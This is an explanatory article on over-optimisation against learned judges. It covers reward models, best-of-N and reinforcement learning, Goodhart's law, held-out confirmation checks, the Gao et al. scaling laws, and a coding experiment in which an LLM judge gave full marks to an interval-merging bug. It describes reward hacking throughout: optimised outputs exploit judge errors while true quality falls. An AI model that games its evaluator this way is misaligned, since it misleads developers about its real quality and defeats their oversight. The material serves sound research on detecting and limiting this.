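# Over-optimisation against a learned judge, and the held-out checks used to detect and limit it

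## Learned judges, optimisation and held-out data

Over-optimisation against a learned judge can occur when developers improve an AI system by raising a score that another model, the judge, produces. The score stands in for the quality people want from an output (the target quality), such as correctness or considered human preference. Because judges make mistakes, a search that keeps the highest-scoring outputs will also keep some that the judge overrates. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the target quality stalls or falls. Researchers also discuss this problem under the names reward hacking and specification gaming.

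Developers use judges because human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because no simple algorithm defines truthfulness or safety (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. Unlike the question of who is president, the question of which poem is better has no right answer, but a developer who wants better poems still needs a number to optimise.

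### Reward models and language-model graders

One kind of learned judge is the reward model, which developers train on human (or simulated) preferences to give a response a numerical score. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance of a preference to the difference between two scores:

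$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ across all the pairs. The loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score.

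*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model on preference pairs as logistic regression on score differences. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The same work therefore recommends checking a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effect. The labels also record which response won but not why. If the winning responses in the training data were usually longer, a reward model can fit many of the labels by giving longer responses higher scores.

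The other kind of judge is an existing language model that needs no fitting. A developer writes grading instructions and gives them to the model along with the output. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models. Under this prompt, the model must compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignoring their order and length. It must then give a short explanation followed by a verdict for one answer, the other, or a tie. With other prompts, the model marks each answer separately against a rubric or an answer key.

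Telling a judge model to ignore length or order does not guarantee that it will. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for twelve kinds of bias and found severe bias in most of the judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong general model of early 2025, and a reward model built for judging.

### Three ways to optimise against a judge

The simplest method is best-of-N: generate N candidates for a prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. The model itself does not change, but the outputs that reach the user do. KL divergence measures how far the optimised outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For an optimised distribution $\pi$ and a starting distribution $\pi_0$ it is

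$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the new one favours outputs that the old one almost never produced. For best-of-N, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. Choosing among 4 candidates gives about 0.6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), among 1,000 about 6, and among 60,000 about 10, so moving the outputs a little further takes many times more candidates.

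Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model generates responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, over many rounds. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so they maximise the average score minus $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the starting model. However, KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, and they note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

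The third method leaves the model's weights unchanged and edits the text or code around it: its instructions, its worked examples, or the tools and steps of an agent (a system that acts over several steps). A person or another language model proposes an edit. The developers run the edited version, called the candidate, on a set of items and compare its average judge score with that of the incumbent, the version in use. If the candidate meets an acceptance rule, it replaces the incumbent. The process then repeats from the version that was kept. Best-of-N compares answers to a single prompt, whereas this search compares averages over a sample of prompts, so every decision depends partly on which prompts happen to be in the sample.

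### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, require only selection on an imperfect score.

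The regressional form is selection on noise. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error that averages zero. Candidates with very high scores then tend to have both good quality and a lucky error. When quality $Q$ and error $Z$ both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of a candidate with score $s$ is

$$E[Q \mid s] = \mu + (s - \mu)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

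where $\mu$ is the average quality. If quality and error vary equally, a candidate that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still predicts higher quality, so more selection wastes effort without doing harm.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this reassurance fails when extreme errors are common enough. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

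In the extremal form, selection moves outputs into regions where the judge was never accurate. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Longer answers may always be better within the training data, so a reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any that people compared. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the judge can look sound on ordinary outputs until it fails.

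A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes this concrete. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two are common, with a probability of 0.49 each, and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of only 0.02 and an acceptability of 0.4. The judge's score is partly acceptability and partly a spurious feature, and comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The judge ranks the two common answers correctly, and so looks reliable on nearly everything the model writes. Applying best-of-N to these numbers gives the following averages:

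| N | Judge's score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

A little selection helps, because it mostly picks the better of the two common answers. With 100 draws, the rare answer appears 87% of the time and is selected whenever it appears. The score keeps rising as the number of draws increases. The experiments on summaries and simulated preferences measured curves of the same general shape for real reward models.

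### Sampling error and systematic judge error

A measured gain can be false because of sampling error or systematic judge error. Sampling error comes from which items happened to be in the sample, and it disappears on average with new items. Systematic judge error is a mistake that the judge repeats on new items. Lambert makes a similar distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation. In overfitting, the score falls on new data from the same task, while in over-optimisation the score improves on new data too but doesn't measure quite the right thing.

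Take a company whose help-desk assistant answers customers, with a language model grading the answers from 0 to 10. The judge adds half a point for every extra 100 words, whatever those words are worth. The incumbent writes answers of 200 words. A candidate prompt produces answers of 400 words which customers find exactly as good and no better. The true gain is zero and the judge will report one point on average. On the 50 items used in the search the candidate also has some luck, so the measured gain is 1.3:

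$$\underbrace{1.3}_{\text{measured gain}} = \underbrace{0}_{\text{true gain}} + \underbrace{1.0}_{\text{systematic judge error}} + \underbrace{0.3}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

The company now scores both versions on 5,000 new prompts with the same judge. If the gain on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error falls from 0.28 to 0.03. The measured gain settles near 1.0, with a 95% interval from about 0.94 to 1.06. The larger sample removes nearly all the luck but leaves the false gain, so adding more prompts will not help. A held-out judge can expose the false gain. This is a second source of scores that the search never optimises against, such as customers who rate whether the answer solved their problem. Here, the customers' ratings show no gain.

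A second language model may or may not do the same job. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured length bias on pairs in which the longer response contained filler. Three of the five models favoured the longer response, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44. Claude slightly favoured the shorter one, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. If the company replaced one judge that favours length with another, its results would still show the false gain.

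Adding more language models as judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By a standard formula, $k$ judges with average error correlation $\bar\phi$ carry about $k / (1 + (k-1)\bar\phi)$ independent votes, which is 2.2 for this panel. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests. People, or a program that runs the code, are more likely to make different errors.

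Systematic error does less damage when it falls equally on every candidate. Suppose a judge marks answers right or wrong. It passes a share $q_1$ of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and fails a share $q_0$ of the incorrect ones (its specificity). If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge will pass a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

of all answers. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a system that is right half the time appears to be right 60% of the time. When both rates are the same for two systems, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, a quantity known as Youden's J. An imperfect judge that is still better than chance then shrinks the difference and leaves its direction alone.

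The estimated difference between two systems can have the wrong sign when the judge's error rates depend on which system wrote the answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. For one judge, J was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. On these questions, a correction that assumed equal error rates gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference between the models, although the true difference was positive. Optimisation tends to create this situation because it favours candidates that produce the kind of answer the judge overrates.

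### Selection, confirmation and test data

Developers guard against sampling error by using different items for different purposes. During the search, they compare candidates on the selection set. They can use this set as often as they like, but the winner's score on it is biased upwards because luck helped decide which candidate won. This bias is called the winner's curse, and its size depends on the number of candidates and the noise in their scores.

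Developers do not use the confirmation set during the search. Once the search produces a candidate, they run it and the incumbent on the confirmation set and apply the acceptance rule to the results. If the candidate fails and they try another, they have learnt something about the confirmation set, and after enough rounds it works as a second selection set. A test set is for estimating how good the final system is, and no decision about which version to keep should depend on it.

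Splitting the items does not expose a judge's errors if the same judge scores every set. In the help-desk example, the longer answers would have passed a confirmation set scored by the original judge, and management would have seen the same false gain if that judge had scored the test set. Human ratings cost more, so using them for confirmation usually means fewer items and wider error bars. For a candidate that might be exploiting the judge, a few hundred human ratings are still more useful than thousands more scores from the same model.

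### Non-inferiority and lower confidence bounds

A higher average can hide damage to one slice, a defined part of the task such as a topic or a user group. A non-inferiority check tests that a candidate is not worse than a reference by more than a margin fixed in advance. The method comes from drug trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), compares the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the difference with the margin $M$. With $C$ for the incumbent's average quality and $T$ for the candidate's, the candidate passes if

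$$\text{upper bound of } (C - T) < M$$

The margin exists so that a candidate can pass even if it is slightly worse. However, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) warns in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) that a trial which cannot detect real differences makes treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. By the same reasoning, a learned judge that gives nearly every answer the same mark will pass almost any candidate.

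A lower confidence bound is a value that the true quantity exceeds with a stated probability, and developers can rank or accept candidates by it instead of by the average, which penalises uncertainty. For an average gain $\bar d$ over $n$ items with standard deviation $s$, the 95% bound is roughly

$$L = \bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

For the help-desk candidate on its 50 selection items, this gives 1.3 − 0.47 = 0.83. The bound is well above zero, although the true gain is zero. The formula accounts only for uncertainty about which items were sampled.

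The judge is a separate source of uncertainty, and a bound can cover part of it if people label some of the same outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from $m_1$ answers that people marked correct and $m_0$ that they marked incorrect. They use the two rates to correct the raw score, and the variance of the corrected accuracy $\hat\theta$ is approximately

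$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Scoring more test items shrinks only the first term in the brackets. Suppose the judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ passes 70% of answers, and people label 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The corrected accuracy is 67%, and even with unlimited test items the 95% interval extends about 8 percentage points either way. With reward models, another approach is to train several and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, which is the idea behind pessimistic ensembles.

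The human labels have to come from the outputs being evaluated. The correction by Lee and colleagues remains valid when the mix of test items changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler recommends checking that assumption separately for each model under comparison. In the help-desk case, labels collected on the incumbent's 200-word answers would give the judge's error rates for answers of that length, which may not hold for the candidate's 400-word answers.

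## Summaries and simulated preferences: how over-optimisation was first measured

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early measurement of over-optimisation that used people's judgements as the standard. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Developers at the time usually scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues instead asked people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and used reinforcement learning to optimise the summarising model against that reward model.

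To find out how far they could optimise against the reward model, they trained several versions of the summariser with KL penalties from strong to weak, so that some stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. People then compared each version's summaries with the ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts. With light optimisation, people chose the model's summaries more often. With more optimisation, people chose them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's score was negatively correlated with human preference. The over-optimised summaries were long, badly written and full of odd mannerisms, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

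When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by best-of-N, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under reward models trained on human comparisons. Quality still peaked and then fell under the reward models. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, for summarisation, reinforcement learning could reach around 10 nats of KL divergence before true quality started to fall.

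### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring one preference rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 human comparisons, and fitting a formula to curves like this requires such a measurement at many levels of optimisation and for many reward models. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold reward model. They defined its score as the true quality of an output, so they could measure that quality for any output without collecting more human comparisons.

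The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. The language model being optimised, which had 1.2 billion parameters in the main experiments, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way, kept back 10,000 for validation and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, after two smaller ones were dropped for doing little better than chance. Gao and colleagues then optimised the language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They set the starting model's average score to zero and the gold scores' standard deviation to one.

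Measuring best-of-N for many values of N might seem to need a new run each time. OpenAI describes a shortcut, which Gao and colleagues used. Generate a large number $L$ of responses once and rank them by proxy score from worst to best. In a random subset of size $N$, the response with rank $i$ wins if it is in the subset and all the others rank below it, which has probability

$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{L}{N}$$

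Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected result of best-of-N for any $N$ up to $L$.

One example from the experiments shows the results for a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy in this example had 12 million parameters.

| N | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
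| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the right answer highest among ten candidates, but among a hundred it scored a wrong answer involving a tornado highest. Results on single prompts vary erratically like this, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. As optimisation increased, the average proxy score kept rising, while the average gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. The proxy score alone would have shown only the rise, however many prompts were tested.

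### The two formulas and where they peak

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ by method and proxy. A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper early gain, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier and lower peak.

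Gao and colleagues chose both formulas after trying several shapes, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence for them. The evidence for the best-of-N formula is stronger, because they chose it using data up to N = 1,000 before running the experiment up to N = 60,000, where it still fitted. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. Alternatives with a finite slope either predicted the later part of the curve worse or needed an extra constant.

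The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The whole gain is gone at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which gives

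$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

Here the gain falls to zero at $d = e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If the peak is at the 10 nats that OpenAI reports for summarisation, $\alpha$ is about 2.15 times $\beta$.

The usual conversion from $N$ to KL divergence rests on the assumption that no two responses tie. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score below a given one. Under the starting model $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner of $N$ draws has density $N u^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

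$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula can overstate the divergence when responses tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a case in which the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$ while the formula grows without limit. This happens with a model that has only two equally likely answers, because selection can at most return the same one every time. The formula is more accurate for long responses, which rarely repeat.

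Gao and colleagues plot their constants without listing them, so this example uses made-up values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gold score then peaks at 1.25, when $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

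Sampling four candidates per prompt gives more than half of the best possible gain, and sampling a hundred gives 94% of it. Getting the remaining 6% takes another 1,300 candidates. Beyond that point the gain shrinks slowly at first, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion candidates. In this example, best-of-N with a realistic number of candidates wastes computation long before it does serious harm.

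Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, because each step starts from the model the last step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

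They also interpret the constants in terms of Goodhart's law. The difference between the early slopes of the proxy and gold curves would reflect the regressional effect (noise), and $\beta$ would mostly reflect the extremal effect (unfamiliar outputs). Independent, normally distributed noise does not make quality fall, so the observed decline requires either a different kind of noise or something like the extremal effect.

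Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the language model on the preference pairs themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality still deteriorated, often before training had gone through the data once.

### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

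Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and could be optimised further before those scores began to fall. Both best-of-N constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $\alpha$ the same for all sizes and let only $\beta$ fall as proxy size increased. This let them predict the peak for one proxy size from experiments on others.

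More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686 (random guessing gives 0.693), four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training, on the outputs of the current model, and refit the reward model each time. Gao and colleagues calculate from their reinforcement-learning formula that this would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distance $d$ is split evenly into $k$ rounds. With a single round, the score peaks at $\beta d^*$, and covering the same distance in four rounds would multiply that score by $1 + \log 4$, or about 2.4. They did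 not test this prediction, and it must fail for large $k$ because the formula breaks down over very short distances.

Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model performed better before optimisation and gained less from it, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This result was less expected, because a more capable model might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, however, and neither model was capable enough to work out how to deceive the proxy. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

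They also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their combination of size and training data, and found weak evidence for it. If this held generally, developers could choose a judge by its accuracy on held-out pairs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested the idea with language models as judges of creative writing. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 14 billion. On a fixed set of stories, proxies that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than proxies that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched settings, training against the proxies that answered at once produced the better writing model, as rated by the gold judge. The two kinds of proxy were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have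 caused the difference.

One pair of runs shows that training against a more accurate judge can produce a worse model. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge on 60% of pairs before training and 83% after. The writing model trained against the 83% judge rose to a gold rating of 803 (on a scale like that of chess ratings), then fell to 501 by step 460. The model trained against the 60% judge was at 542 at that step. Stopping the first run near its peak would have given a much better model.

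### KL penalties and stopping early

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as training without one and stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, and it made training settle at a smaller divergence. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

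A developer can therefore set a divergence budget directly: track KL divergence during training and stop when it reaches a fixed value. Their formulas also give the cost of choosing the wrong value. If training stops at a fraction $f$ of the KL divergence of the peak, the share of the best gain that remains is

$$2\sqrt f - f \quad \text{(best-of-}N\text{)}, \qquad \sqrt f\,\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log f\big) \quad \text{(reinforcement learning)}$$

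The fraction of the peak gain that remains at a given multiple of the peak's divergence does not depend on $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Stopping at half the peak's divergence keeps 91% of the gain with best-of-N and 95% with reinforcement learning. Continuing to four times the peak's divergence leaves none of the gain with best-of-N and 61% with reinforcement learning. When the position of the peak is uncertain, it is safer to stop too early than too late.

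The proxy's score keeps rising after target quality peaks, so it cannot show where the peak is. Finding the peak requires measuring target quality at several points during optimisation, using people or another held-out judge. An optimisation budget found for one method does not carry over to another.

A small divergence also does not guarantee safety when a judge makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some models obtain arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. Suppose the starting model produces one particular meaningless output once in a million responses, and the judge overrates it by 1,000 points. An optimised model that gives this output 1% of the time raises its average score by 10 points. Its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2. The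 paper also proves that loosening the penalty improves results when the errors are light-tailed.

### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied data and divergence but had no single formula for both. In September 2026, researchers who repeated the gold design with newer models proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

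$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Their explanation treats optimisation as choosing among responses whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $k$ such responses is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$ better than the mean. A budget of $K$ nats allows about as much selection as choosing among $e^K$ responses, so the gain cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The number of comparisons also limits the gain. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different responses and gives no information about the rest, so even an unlimited budget cannot do much better than picking the best of $2M$.

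It follows that increasing the divergence budget $K$ helps until $K$ is of the order of $\log M$, after which only more comparisons help. For 100,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is 11.5 nats, and doubling the data adds 0.7. The proofs don't settle the exact figure, because the selection method they construct stops improving at about 6 nats with this much data, while the upper limit allows about 12. The rule describes how a budget should grow with the data, but a developer still has to find the initial budget by measurement.

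A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled responses to prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the peak gold score. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks ($R^2$). When the researchers reversed a third of the labels as noise, it still accounted for about 95 to 96%.

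The fit is better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost equally well (99.0% against 99.2%), though the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. A linear fit in $\sqrt M$ reached only 80%, which rules out growth that fast. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%.

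Unlike the earlier curves, the formula levels off and never declines, partly because each plotted point is the peak of a curve, which leaves out whatever happened after it. The theory has no decline either, because a developer with a larger budget can leave some of it unused, and the ideal judge in the proofs gives an average score to any response it has no data on. Optimising against such a judge eventually stops helping, but does no harm on average. Ordinary training does not ensure that a reward model behaves this way. The model can give a very high score to a kind of response that was almost absent from its data, and selection then finds it. The 2026 formula is best read as a ceiling on the gain, and the formulas of Gao and colleagues as a description of what happens when a developer keeps optimising past the peak.

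### How far a gold model can stand for people

A gold model also makes errors, which the design treats as correct. In the riddle, it scored the pothole higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people really want as the main limitation of their work, since a second round of over-optimisation can happen there undetected. They add that reward models may be too similar to one another for the simulation to carry over to people, since a proxy and the gold model can share the same bias.

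Raychev and colleagues are similarly careful about their gold judge, which they trained on votes for Reddit stories. On human-written stories it had not seen, the judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time. This does not show whether people would agree with the judge about stories a model writes after hundreds of optimisation steps, and a limited check with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

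*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared simulated and human preferences. With human labels, the win rate of optimised models rose and then fell as the reward model's score increased. Plain GPT-4 labels produced no such fall, and made best-of-1024 look much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the human data. The fall appeared once the simulated annotators varied in their judgements, as people do. The proposed explanation is that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. Inconsistency cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found a decline with perfectly consistent labels. But a simulation whose labels are more consistent than people's can make a method look safer than it is.

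Some of the theory can do without a gold model. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, started from items that several people had rated, including summaries, translations and stories. They made the optimisation itself artificial by gradually giving more weight to the items with high judge scores. For small amounts of optimisation they prove that the gain in human-rated quality is approximately $Ad + Bd^2$, with $d$ again the square root of KL divergence. This is the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues with $\beta = -B$. The first constant is

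$$A = \sqrt 2\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma_r}$$

where $J$ is the human rating, $r$ the judge's score and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of that score. A judge that correlates perfectly with people reaches the ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and one with a correlation of 0.5 gets half of it. $B$ depends on how good the items at the extremes of the judge's scale are, which explains why two judges with the same overall correlation can produce different curves.

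Choi and colleagues estimated both constants from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the other 70% more accurately than with $A$ alone. When they trained a language model instead of reweighting a fixed set, the gain was about half of what the idealised calculation gave. A learned reward model again supplied the scores in that experiment. Their predictions stop at 0.10 nats, and even choosing between two candidates takes 0.19 nats by the best-of-N formula. A negative $B$ shows that the gain is beginning to level off, but cannot show whether quality will later fall. For stronger optimisation, the evidence from people is still mainly the summarisation curve and the human data in *AlpacaFarm*.

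## Python code selected by a packaged judge

A program can measure the target quality of code directly, so an experiment needs neither a gold model nor human raters. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) used such measurements to test G-Eval, a language-model judge in the open-source package DeepEval that developers can install and run without training anything. A developer writes grading criteria and names the parts of an output to grade, and can add evaluation steps, a rubric and a pass mark. Gozel followed the documentation, took the stronger option wherever it offered a choice, and ran the judge on Claude Opus 4.8.

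The search was a repeated form of best-of-N. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote eight Python solutions to a task. The loop scored them, kept the best two as the starting point for the next eight, and went on for 12 rounds, which makes 96 candidates per run. The score was

$$\text{combined score} = \tfrac12\,(\text{share of visible tests passed}) + \tfrac12\,(\text{judge's score})$$

A separate set of hidden tests checked whether the code was correct, and the loop never used their results. Gozel counted a candidate as diverged if its combined score was at least 0.8 but it failed the hidden tests. A candidate that passes every visible test already has 0.5, so it needs a judge score of only 0.6 to reach 0.8.

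The experiment covered four small tasks, with two runs each, and cost about £27. Gozel had set a rule in advance for admitting tasks, and it excluded all four. Gozel ran them anyway, reported all the results and called the rule a design error.

### The bug the judge praised

In one task, the program had to merge intervals that overlap or touch. Of the 96 candidates in each run, 90 diverged in the first and 93 in the second. Every candidate passed every visible test. In the final round, the combined score averaged 0.97 in the first run and 0.96 in the second, so the judge's own score averaged about 0.94 and 0.92. Correctness on the hidden tests was 0.667 in both runs.

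The winning program merged two intervals whenever the second began at most 1 after the first ended. It therefore joined (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4), despite the gap between 2 and 3. The judge gave this program full marks. The judge's explanation included the faulty condition, the same two intervals as an example, and the claim that the code "correctly handles touching intervals". The visible tests could not expose the mistake because their only touching intervals were (1, 2) and (2, 3), which both the correct and the faulty rule merge. A hidden test with random inputs exposed it on the first case.

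*RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a related failure in grading students' mathematics. In two of its examples, the judge identified the student's main error but deducted too little for it, whereas Gozel's judge mistook the error for what the task required. In both cases, a person reading the judge's explanation could have spotted the problem, but an automatic loop uses only the score.

The gap between score and correctness was present from the first round, whereas the over-optimisation curves for reward models separate slowly. Sonnet made this mistake readily, and the loop kept it. A control run suggests that the choice of judge mattered a great deal. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and everything else the same, only 4 of 96 candidates diverged and the final code was fully correct. Making the judge stricter, by turning its score into a pass or fail, did not prevent the problem, and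 that run ended with a combined score of 1.0 and correctness of 0.83.

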